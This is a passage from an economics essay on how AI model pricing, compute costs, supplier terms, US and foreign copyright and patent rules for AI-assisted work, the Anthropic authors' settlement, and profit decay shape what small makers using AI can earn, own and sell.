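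These contracts could help or hurt the people who build on Claude. If demand grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, the company will be paying for idle computers and will have good reason to cut prices. If demand grows faster, it will have to rent more computing at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, and will have less reason to offer discounts.

### Large customers and small ones

Two customers each provided about 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $550 million. Anthropic did not name them, but some investors suspected they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding tool, according to 程. If the investors were right, Cursor, which was losing money on its sales, was one of Anthropic's most important sources of revenue.

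Revenue was somewhat less concentrated in 2026. No customer provided more than 10 percent in the first nine months, though the five largest together provided about 25 percent, an average of $1.7 billion each. In the 12 months to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and accounted for 74 percent of revenue. The other roughly 40 million customers spent an average of about $230 each.

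A customer who spends $1.7 billion can ask for a lower price, since Anthropic would notice if it left, while a customer who spends $230 pays the list price. If two makers sell the same product built on the same model, the smaller one can therefore pay more for each request. This offsets some of the advantage that cheap AI gives people who start with little money.

### What Polsia charges

Some companies sell the whole process of building a business to people who can't or don't want to do it themselves. One is Polsia, which Ben Broca runs without employees. Users supply an idea, and Polsia's AI agents build the product, fix faults, answer customers and run advertising campaigns. In *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026), Broca says the agents work on the business each night and then email the user a report. He describes Polsia as a chance for the "99%" who are not technical and don't live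 near Silicon Valley or New York.

In March 2026 Polsia was selling at a rate of $4.5 million a year. Later, with 10,000 paying customers, it was on course for $10 million a year. That is an average of about $83 per customer per month, though some may pay much less or much more.

An $83 monthly bill is small compared with a developer's salary, but not compared with what a new business usually earns. The median software project on Indie Hackers takes in $169 a month, and about half of that would go to Polsia. The user might also have to pay for advertising and give a payment company or an app store a share of each sale.

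Polsia, too, has to pay suppliers out of the $83, which is why Broca lost money on many customers before switching to free models. Broca also relies on an outside law firm and a company that runs infrastructure for AI agents, and calls these suppliers a "virtual team". Like the app maker in the first example, Broca passes on part of what users pay.

The pricing model of a company like Polsia determines who bears the risk. With a flat fee of $83 a month, a user whose business earns nothing loses about $1,000 in a year. If Polsia instead took 10 percent of sales, that user would owe nothing, while a user with sales of $5,000 a month would pay $500 a month.

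### Charging for results

Model suppliers could also ask for a share of what their customers earn, but Anthropic's listed prices are the same however much a customer earns. The company charges by the token, with separate rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million written, and the more capable Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. Customers who run agents on Anthropic's own systems pay another 8 cents for each hour an agent is active. Subscriptions start at $20 a month.

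Anthropic still gets some of the benefit when its customers succeed, because it charges for use and growing businesses send more requests. By September 2026, customers who had been paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

Scientific discoveries are harder for a supplier to profit from in this way. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. The agents helped identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. Even if every token had been billed as Fable 5.1 output, the list price would have been $10,500. If a customer used the same amount of AI to make a discovery worth $100 million, Anthropic would receive about 0.01 percent of its value.

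A supplier therefore has a reason to ask for a stake in discoveries, or to do the research itself. Anthropic has its own life-sciences laboratory, but it has not reported significant revenue from scientific research. OpenAI and Ginkgo have not said whether OpenAI gets a share of sales from their protein project.

Suppliers can also take more value by moving into their customers' markets, as they did in coding. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with Spellbook, a company that uses AI to review contracts. Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. The risk of losing customers gives suppliers some reason to hold back, though Anthropic may have gained more from lawyers than it lost from Spellbook.

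### Switching to another model

Spellbook could leave because OpenAI sold something similar. Many companies already buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new model does a task better. A maker that switches has to test its product again and may need to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, but this is far easier than replacing an app store that controls how customers install the product.

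Business customers also have reason to look for cheaper models. An adviser told Axios that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). In the same article, Matt Rogers, chief executive of the household appliance company Mill, says some open models are just as good "without the price tag".

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. BCG had expected rivals to take two to three years to match a given model technology. If Raschka is right, the lead is much shorter than that.

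A three-month lag between the best closed models and open ones limits what suppliers can charge for ordinary work. If the best closed model of early September was good enough for an app, an open one could probably run it by December. Suppliers can still charge a premium for tasks that only the newest models do well, and benchmark scores may miss differences that matter in a particular product. Companies that hesitate to send their data to China can use US providers such as Fireworks, which run a slightly older Kimi model on US servers and offer not to keep customers' data.

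So far, competition has lowered Anthropic's prices only modestly. Price cuts on new models and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher. Judging by Mozilla's figures, many customers also still choose to pay for closed models.

Open models may be most valuable to a small maker as a fallback, as they were for Broca. A maker whose product already works with an open model can reject a price increase and keep operating if a supplier withdraws.

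## Whether paying for computing becomes the new capital requirement

An AI subscription at $20 a month costs too little to stop many people from starting a business. But a richer rival can pay for dozens of agents that work day and night. If the extra work produces a much better product, founders will need money for computing just as they used to need it for salaries.

The venture capital investor Tunguz (2026) thinks paying for computing is already becoming a capital requirement in software. He compares software to a "24-hour factory" with AI as the heavy machinery.

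A company with regular sales can pay a large AI bill out of revenue, but someone who spends three months building a first product has to find the money before selling anything.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own staff, found that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. The table assumes 250 working days a year and, for comparison, prices an engineer's time at $150 an hour, the rate used by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems.

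| | Cost for a year |
|---|---|
| A $20 monthly subscription | $240 |
| A $200 monthly subscription | $2,400 |
| An engineer at $150 an hour | $300,000 |
| AI used by the median OpenAI researcher | $600,000 |
| AI used by top OpenAI researchers | up to $5.75 million |

The median researcher used as much AI in one day as a $200 subscription costs in a year.

OpenAI is far from a typical user, though, because it runs its own models and pays what they cost to run rather than the list price. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, spends about 15 cents to serve each dollar of use, AI with a list price of $2,400 a day costs it about $360 a day, or $90,000 a year, which is much less than an engineer costs. But when computing is scarce, OpenAI also gives up whatever customers would have paid for the computing it uses.

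OpenAI can also earn far more from a small improvement than most companies can. A slightly better model is worth something to every customer, whereas a slightly better booking program for dentists might bring in a few hundred dollars a month. The researchers also don't pay for the AI themselves, so they have little personal reason to stop when the benefit gets small.

Their median use rose from $14 a day in late March, according to Tunguz, to more than $600 by mid-August, according to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026). *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October that the researchers' spending was doubling roughly every month. A year of monthly doubling would multiply it by about 4,000. Epoch AI also estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so even OpenAI can't sustain monthly doubling for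 long.

Most people outside the company use far less. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that a little over 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. Differences between companies are also fairly modest. Tokenfeed, an AI news site, reports from OpenAI's customer data that companies at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical ones, up from twice as much a year earlier. If a typical company spent $50 a month per worker, a company at the 95th percentile would spend $175, which a small founder could match, at least for now.

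### Cheaper models and larger bills

The price of AI has fallen quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens dropped from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Token prices can overstate the drop, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole tests in science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025 (*The Price of Progress*, 2025). The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

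Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model scored best rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because small improvements in the top score took much more computing. For example, if the price of computing falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the bill grows tenfold.

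A founder's bill can rise in the same way. Suppose a founder uses 100 million tokens a month at $2 per million. A year later, a model of the same quality costs 40 cents per million, and a new, better model costs $2.

| | Tokens a month | Price per million | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 million | $2.00 | $200 |
| Next year, same work | 100 million | $0.40 | $40 |
| Next year, agents doing 20 times as much | 2 billion | $0.40 | $800 |
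| Next year, the same agents on the better model | 2 billion | $2.00 | $4,000 |

The founder can still do this year's work next year for $40. If customers are happy with the same product, AI has become cheaper. But if rivals spend $4,000 a month and customers come to expect what that pays for, the founder's $40 of AI may produce something nobody wants to buy.

Both trends are less certain than they look. Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in general use, so costs may have fallen more slowly for real work. For programming, Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to rule out the possibility that costs hadn't fallen at all. Their estimate of rising costs for top-performing models uses only five to seven record-setting models per test.

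### How much extra spending buys

A founder with $200 can compete with one who has $2,000 if the first few dollars spent on AI bring most of the benefit. In Evans and Jovanovic's formula for a business's output, θk^α, the exponent α sets how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. A founder who spends ten times as much produces 26 percent more if α is 0.1 and almost eight times as much if α is 0.9.

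When one agent keeps working on one task, the benefit seems to shrink quickly. Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used METR's data to compare agents' costs on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person would take. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or about $10 per task, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $240 per task. The longer tasks were less than three times as long but cost about 25 times as much. A human engineer would also have charged about $240 for a two-hour task, and would probably have failed less often than the agent, which failed about half the time.

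Ord suspects that the data overstated OpenAI's prices, perhaps by several times. Correcting this would lower both costs but should leave the ratio between them about the same.

These figures suggest that skill can replace some of the spending on computing. A founder who could split a two-hour job into three 40-minute ones might pay $30 or less instead of $240. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the job and check that the parts fit together.

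METR tested more recent agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two regular contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to make the training 1 percent faster, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave AI agents budgets of more than $10,000 and looked for the spending level at which people would have achieved as much for the same money, which turned out to be $3,000 or less. The best agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real progress before reaching that level, while two older models made none.

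METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, leaving few for a second agent with the same reach. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher. METR's agents also spent 70 to 90 percent of most budgets on experiments. This was probably wasteful, but METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have improved the best result they could achieve.

This is encouraging for a founder with a few thousand dollars and one product to improve, but less so if a rival has many products to improve. A rival with $100,000 could put $2,000 into each of fifty separate problems and get good value from agents on all of them. METR tested agents working alone, whereas a rich company can pay for people and agents together. METR expects agents eventually to become good enough that people no longer overtake them at any budget, and money would then buy progress much as Laine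 predicted.

For now, human attention limits how many agents one person can use well, because a founder with a hundred agents would spend much of the day finding out which ones had failed. In OpenAI's September figures, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. By November, agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, but they still failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for running models.

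A founder with less money can also wait for the same performance to get cheaper. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gundlach and colleagues found that a model costing 10 cents to test did about as well as one costing $1 had done three months earlier. But on difficult science questions, progress was only about half as fast when they held spending constant, so how much a poorer founder loses by waiting depends on the kind of work.

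### Companies' complaints about their bills

Many companies that can afford a lot of AI doubt that it is worth the money. In June 2026, Sam Altman called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios. The consultancy Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40 percent had cut costs by less than 10 percent with AI.

The survey is only weak evidence that the spending was wasted. A company could have used AI to win customers without cutting costs, and a 9 percent saving can be worth a lot to a large company. Still, large companies would have less to complain about if AI spending reliably improved results. Their experience suggests that a small founder doesn't fall behind just because a rival spends more on AI.

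### Who pays for the computing

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes how his team of three ran 100 agents for 30 days, at about $13,000 per agent. Much of this paid for a faster setting, without which the bill would have been about $300,000, or $3,000 per agent.

Steinberger works for OpenAI, which covered the bill as a research investment. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the software. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, OpenClaw has 3.2 million users, and OpenAI lets them run agents on a $23-a-month subscription.

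Heavy users of flat-rate subscriptions get similar help on a smaller scale. *State of AI coding spend*, a forum post based on records from 800 developers, estimates that about half of them used AI worth at least $1,000 a month at list prices. Most paid $100 to $200 for a Claude subscription. People who share their usage records are probably heavier users than most, so the typical subscriber must get much less.

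Anthropic may not lose money even on these developers. At 15 cents per dollar of use, $1,000 of use costs it $150, which a $200 subscription would cover but a $100 one would not.

A supplier can withdraw this help at any time. Anthropic stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw and similar programs on its flat-rate plans because agents that make thousands of requests a day used too much computing. A founder who relied on such a plan would have had to pay by the token or switch supplier. OpenAI changed its subscription tiers in September 2026, and *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) linked the change to a shortage of computing.

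Free credits can also cover a startup's early bills, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Credits cost a supplier much less than their face value. At 15 cents on the dollar, $10,000 of credits would cost it about $1,500. In return, the supplier may gain a customer whose product already works with its model. The founder gives up no shares but has to pay the normal price once the credits run out, and the product may then lose money.

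Investors usually want part of the company. Suppose a founder needs $600,000 for a year of AI use at the level of OpenAI's median researcher. If an investor provides the money and values the company at $3 million including the investment, the investor gets 20 percent. A founder who could build the same product with a $200 subscription would keep the whole company. Expensive computing can therefore make founders less wealthy even when they can easily raise the money.

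### Models that are not for sale

AI companies can use their own models before anyone else, no matter how much a founder can pay. The software developer Willison (2026) guesses that spending by OpenAI's researchers jumped when they got an unreleased model. Zach Mink, of the newsletter The Rundown, argues that early access gives these companies time to work out how best to use a model, and that large budgets then let them apply what they learn on a huge scale.

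Safety restrictions can narrow access further. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was still training, might have reached the company's "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. It then allowed its own researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that many consumers can use the best commercially available models today, but warn that only people and organisations with large budgets could have access if the cost of running those models keeps rising.

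Open-weight models limit how long a restriction matters, though the delay varies with the work. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Such a delay may hardly matter to someone making a bookkeeping app, but a startup that looks for security flaws would spend those months competing with companies whose models can find flaws its own misses.

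## What a maker who uses AI can own and license

A founder who can afford the computing and builds a good product can still lose the profit to competitors who copy the product. The profit on the $30 app was $18 a sale, so a legal right that keeps equally good copies off the market is worth up to that much. A maker without such a right has to profit from something competitors can't copy, such as a loyal audience.

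Licensing also depends on being able to exclude people, because few will pay for permission to use something they are free to take.

### Five ways to stop a copier

| Protection | What the owner can stop | What a rival may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying the actual code, words, pictures or sounds | Write a different program that does the same job |
| Patent | Making, using or selling the invention, even by someone who invented it separately | Design a product that works in another way |
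| Trade secret | Getting the secret by theft or a broken promise | Work it out from the product |
| Trademark | Selling under a confusingly similar name or logo | Sell the same thing under a different name |
| Contract | Whatever the other party agreed not to do | Anything, if the rival never signed |

Copyright is free and starts as soon as a person writes or records something original. But Americans have to register a work before they can sue over it. If they register early enough, they can claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. These normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Registering online has usually cost $45 to $65. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026) reports that a new schedule would raise registration fees by 43 percent from 12 November unless Congress objected.

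Registering a US trademark costs a few hundred dollars. A patent often costs over $10,000 with a lawyer's help, and the inventor has to show that the invention is new and not obvious. A trade secret needs no application, but the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Enforcing these rights can cost far more than getting them. Suppose a copier takes half of the app's 1,000 yearly sales, so the maker loses $9,000 a year. Taking a US patent case to trial often costs each side more than $1 million, so a maker this small could not sensibly sue. For copyright claims, a small-claims board charges $100 and can award up to $30,000, but the accused copier can refuse to take part. Makers can also send an app store or video site a free notice asking it to remove a copy. Both routes require the maker to have a copyright in the copied part.

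### Copyright in AI-assisted work

US copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this by trying to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended it.

Thaler claimed no human contribution to the picture, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person using AI as a tool must contribute. The Supreme Court can still take up human authorship in a later case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

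For most makers the more useful guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025), which concludes that using AI to assist human creativity doesn't affect copyright. People keep the rights in whatever they expressed themselves, even if the work also contains AI-made material. But copyright doesn't cover material if a person had too little control over how it expresses the idea. The Office found that prompts alone did not give enough control with the tools generally available at the time.

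The Copyright Office compares prompts to instructions, which convey ideas that copyright does not protect. If a customer tells a painter to paint a cat in a dressing gown, the painter is the author. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office also reasoned that identical prompts can produce different results. When the Office tried a prompt for a cat in a robe reading a newspaper, the AI system filled in many details the prompt had left open, including what the cat wore under the robe.

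The Copyright Office doesn't accept that writing more prompts earns someone a copyright in the result. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025), the Office thinks this would mean rewarding hard work with a copyright, a basis the Supreme Court has rejected. The Office did leave open the possibility that future tools will let prompts control the result closely enough to qualify.

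A maker can still own creative changes to AI output, or a creative arrangement of several outputs. TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* quotes the Copyright Office report's example of a film with AI-made special effects. Copyright covers the film as a whole, but others could reuse the effects separately.

Jason Allen is one of two artists challenging the Office's approach in court. He used more than 600 prompts and some editing in Photoshop to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office offered to register his own contributions if he gave up any claim to the parts made with the image generator Midjourney, and he refused. Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture, so AI users should too.

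The comparison to photography is somewhat persuasive, because Allen rejected many images before he found what he wanted, as a photographer might. But a photographer usually also chooses where to stand and where to point the camera, whereas Midjourney placed nearly every line. The case was ready for a decision early in 2026, but Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described it as pending in July.

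Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026, may have a stronger case. He gave an AI program his photograph of a sunset and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out that the photograph is clearly Sahni's work and is visible in the result. Both artists sued under a law against arbitrary decisions by government agencies. A win might therefore only make the Office examine the facts of each picture more carefully, without settling how much human input copyright requires.

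### Broader protection in China

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in favour of a man named Li against a blogger who had used his picture without permission. Li had made the picture, of a young woman, with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that he was its author because he had chosen the prompts and settings and made adjustments after seeing early results. The US Copyright Office rejects a very similar argument, so Li could stop people copying his picture in China but perhaps not in the United States.

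The court awarded Li 500 yuan, about $70. Chinese courts have since turned down claims by people who could not show how they made their pictures, so even there a maker should keep a record of prompts and drafts. Kenya's copyright tribunal took a similar approach in July 2026, according to Copyright Alliance, ruling that an AI-generated work qualifies for copyright only if the author can prove enough human effort to give it an original character.

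### Patents for AI-assisted inventions

Thaler also tried to name an AI system as the inventor on US patent applications, but an appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human. In *The Final Word?*, Schneider (2026) writes that the Supreme Court's refusal in the copyright case ends Thaler's efforts, "at least for now".

People can still patent inventions they made with AI's help. In guidance issued in November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and lasting idea of the complete, working thing. The guidance replaced 2024 rules that asked whether a person working with AI had made a "significant contribution", a test courts developed to decide which of several people are joint inventors.

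Suppose an engineer works out a new folding hinge and asks AI to calculate the best thickness for each part. The engineer conceived the hinge and can apply for a patent. Someone who asks AI for "a better hinge" and gets a complete design has a much weaker claim, because recognising that a design is good isn't the same as conceiving it. The Patent Office may never ask how the invention came about, but a rival accused of copying it could raise the question in court and get the patent cancelled.

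### One song and one program

Suppose a woman writes the lyrics to a song, has an AI music service produce forty versions, and swaps two sections of the one she likes best. She also makes a booking program for dentists. A coding agent writes 95 percent of the code from her prompts, and she writes the pricing code by hand.

| Part | Who made it | US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the song | The maker | Yes |
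| Melody, singing and instruments | AI, from prompts | Probably none |
| New order of the song's sections | The maker | Perhaps, in the arrangement only |
| Pricing code | The maker | Yes |
| The other 95 percent of the code | AI, from prompts | Probably none |
| How the parts of the program fit together | The maker, with AI | Perhaps, if the choices were creative and hers |

Anyone could probably use the song's instrumental track in an advertisement without paying her, but not her words. If AI had also written the words, she would own almost nothing in the song except perhaps the order of its sections. When she registers either work, she has to tell the Copyright Office about any substantial part that AI made.

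Weak copyright hurts her more with the song than with the program, because everyone who listens to the song gets a copy of the sound. She can run the program on her own server, where dentists use it without seeing the code, so she can keep the code as a trade secret. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies whose software is largely written by AI are relying more on trade secrets. They are also recording what their engineers contribute and keeping people involved in the most valuable projects.

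None of this stops a rival from studying what the program does and having AI build another one. Full copyright would not either, because it protects the code rather than what the code does. For a maker whose rivals copy products mainly by rebuilding them, the uncertainty over copyright in AI-written code may therefore matter less than it first appears. Her best protection is probably a trademark on the program's name and dentists' reluctance to move their appointments to another system.

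Even makers who give software away may need copyright. An open licence, such as OpenClaw's, lets anyone reuse the code if they follow its conditions, but those conditions are hard to enforce if nobody owns the code.

### What suppliers' terms say about output

Under OpenAI's terms, the user owns the output as between the two, and OpenAI transfers to the user whatever rights it has. Anthropic's terms for businesses also transfer its rights. These terms keep the supplier from later claiming the dentist program as its own. But a supplier can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist, so the terms don't help the maker stop others from copying the code. OpenAI also warns that other users may get similar output.

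Both companies forbid customers to use output to develop competing AI models. Anthropic's business terms also bar customers from using its services to build any competing product unless Anthropic approves. Someone making a booking program is unlikely to be affected, but a maker who wants to train a cheap model on Claude's answers needs permission, even though Anthropic treats the maker as the owner of those answers. The restriction could keep the maker paying Anthropic for work that their own model might have done.

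These promises bind only the customer. If the maker publishes some of the output and a stranger trains a model on it, the supplier has no contract with the stranger and probably no copyright in the text. A contract therefore protects the supplier less than copyright would, but the supplier can enforce it easily by closing the customer's account.

Music services often tie commercial rights to a paid plan. Suno, for example, has let paying subscribers earn money from their songs but limited free users to non-commercial use.

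### Anthropic's settlement with authors

People who wrote books before generative AI usually have the human authorship that copyright requires, and some of them are now getting money from AI companies. Three authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training AI on books could be fair use, which US law allows without permission, but that fair use did not cover keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that summer to settle the case for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

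Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of what is left for each book:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Expenses, administration and awards to the three authors | $20,900,197 |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377,538,692 |
| Books that somebody claimed | 440,490 |
| Amount per book | about $3,127 |

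How much of this the author gets depends on who owns the rights. Authors who published their own books keep all of it. For a trade book whose publishing contract is still in force, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, or about $1,564 each if both file a claim. According to Publishers Weekly's *Opening Shots* (2025), university press books follow the same rule, but textbooks have a separate one. Many publishing contracts already require both sides to share money from copyright lawsuits equally.

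Publishers can collect their half on thousands of books at once. Bloomsbury said the settlement covered 14,087 of its titles, which at $1,500 each would bring in about $21 million, while an author with one of those titles would get $1,500. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors complained that they had done the writing and should not have to share the money, and some publishers claimed more than they were due. If an author and a publisher can't agree, a court-appointed official decides between them.

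Anthropic's copyright payments to authors began in late November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a first instalment of $2,203.56 per book, about 70 percent of the total. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the IPO brought forward the last payment of $450 million, which is now due within 30 days of the share sale.

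Many authors got nothing from the Anthropic settlement because nobody had registered their books in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works. Duplicates account for part of the difference, and the registration rule accounts for much of the rest. Writers whose books were excluded can still sue, but they can't claim statutory damages if the books weren't registered in time. One author wrote that a publisher had cost them $4,500 by not registering three books, while the same publisher was collecting half the money for two others.

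The $3,127 is a payment for past copying, not a licence fee. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that authors gave up only claims about how Anthropic acquired and copied their books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude writes and anything Anthropic does after that date. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, which it says it did not use to train any commercially released model.

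Under the 2025 ruling, an AI company could buy a second-hand book for a few dollars, scan it and train on it legally. If other US courts agree, authors will have little power to charge for training in future, despite the $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic can also afford that sum, which is about what it took in every eight days in the third quarter of 2026.

Courts elsewhere disagree about training. Copyright Alliance reports that in July 2026 the High Court of Delhi sided with OpenAI, at a preliminary stage, in a case about training on news articles. A week later a court in Munich ruled against Suno, finding that its model contained copies of songs represented by GEMA, a German royalty society for songwriters. The court ordered Suno to disclose what it had earned from the infringement, though Suno can appeal.

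### Record companies and AI music services

Record companies have used lawsuits to get continuing payments as well as compensation. In October 2025 Universal Music settled its case against the AI music service Udio and licensed its recordings and songs to it, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2025* (2025). The two companies planned a subscription service trained only on licensed music, reportedly from artists who choose to take part. Warner Music made agreements with Udio and Suno the following month.

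None of the companies announced an amount per song, so nobody outside them can compare these deals with the authors' $3,127. Universal receives the money, and each artist's share depends on their contract with Universal. In the Anthropic case, a judge approved and published the rules for dividing the money, but under a private licence the artist may not know the total. An artist who can refuse to take part has some bargaining power, although a service with millions of other recordings can usually do without theirs.

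Sony Music was still suing Udio in July 2026, when it filed a new complaint over 30,117 recordings. If a court counted each recording separately, statutory damages could range from about $23 million at $750 each to about $4.5 billion at $150,000 each. That range gives both sides good reason to settle. A songwriter with one recording could win at most $150,000 in statutory damages, and probably far less, and might spend more than that on lawyers.

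### A record contract for an AI-made singer

Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs credited to Xania Monet, a fictional R&B singer. In September 2025 Billboard reported that the record company Hallwood Media had signed Monet after a bidding war in which offers reached $3 million. The companies did not publish the terms, and record contracts usually pay an advance that the company recovers from later royalties, so the figure may overstate what Jones will keep.

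Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, the singing and instruments on these recordings probably have little or no copyright protection in the United States. Jones's lyrics are protected because she wrote them. She could also offer Hallwood a name listeners recognised, a fast-growing audience and a promise to make her next songs for it. A contract can bind her to that promise whether or not anyone owns the sound of the recordings.

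Streaming services can also pay for a recording without a court deciding who owns it. They pay whoever supplies it under an agreement with them, so Hallwood can earn money as long as people play its version. A stranger could probably put other words to the backing music, but would have to find an audience without using Monet's name.

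## How income from AI-made value becomes wealth

Record companies bid for Telisha Jones because they expected her songs to keep earning money. She could have stayed independent and saved some of that income each year. By signing, she could expect part of the money up front. Other people who make things with AI have much the same choice between saving from what they earn and owning a claim on future income that somebody will buy.

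### What future profit is worth

Savings grow slowly for a small maker. The maker of the $30 app sells 1,000 copies a year and has $25,000 left after paying the bills. Of that, $7,000 is pay for the maker's time and $18,000 is profit. If the maker saves $5,000 a year and earns 5 percent on it, they will have about $63,000 after ten years.

The app is worth something too, because a buyer would pay now to receive its profit later. A simple formula for its value is:

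value = yearly profit ÷ (discount rate + yearly rate at which profit fades)

The discount rate is the yearly return the buyer could expect from a similarly risky investment. The formula adds up the profit from every future year, giving less weight to later years because the buyer has to wait longer for them. It assumes that the first year's profit arrives a year from now and profit then shrinks by the same percentage every year.

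At a discount rate of 10 percent, an app that earns a profit of $18,000 a year forever is worth $180,000, because $180,000 invested elsewhere at 10 percent would earn the same. If rivals copy the app and its profit falls by 40 percent a year, it is worth $36,000, which is $18,000 divided by 0.5, the sum of the discount rate and the rate of decline.

| Yearly fade | Profit in the first year | Profit in the fifth year | Value today |
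|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18,000 | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| 10 percent | $18,000 | $11,800 | $90,000 |
| 20 percent | $18,000 | $7,400 | $60,000 |
| 40 percent | $18,000 | $2,300 | $36,000 |

Easy copying can therefore reduce the wealth by four fifths without reducing this year's income. Nordhaus estimated that before generative AI, innovators' share of the gain shrank by about 20 percent a year, a rate that corresponds to the third row.

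Fading profit also limits how much the maker can save. If profit falls 40 percent a year, the app will earn $45,000 over its life. With steady profit, the maker would earn that much in two and a half years.

Nobody knows the fade rate in advance, and different estimates of it can lead to very different prices. If the maker expects 10 percent and a buyer expects 40 percent, the maker will want $90,000 and the buyer will offer $36,000, so they probably won't agree on a sale. The maker may know the customers better, but also has a reason to sound optimistic.

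Troy Johnston's credit card app earns about $36,000 a year. On the same assumptions, it would be worth $360,000 if the profit lasted and $72,000 if it faded by 40 percent a year. A buyer would offer less than either figure if the app needed Johnston's work to keep running, because the buyer would have to pay someone to replace him.

### Businesses that depend on their owner

Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, measured how much of a business's profit leaves with its owner. They used tax data linking owners to 11 million US "pass-through" firms, whose owners report the profit on their own tax returns. After an owner retired or died early, profit fell by three quarters. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How productive are owner-managers?* (2019), profit fell by 82 percent after the early death of an owner who had been earning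 $1 million.

Smith and colleagues conclude that most of this profit is a return on human capital, meaning everything about the owner that can't be transferred to someone else. That would include the owner's skill and probably the trust of customers who like dealing with them. Part of the profit is pay, because tax rules give many owners a reason to take their wages as profit.

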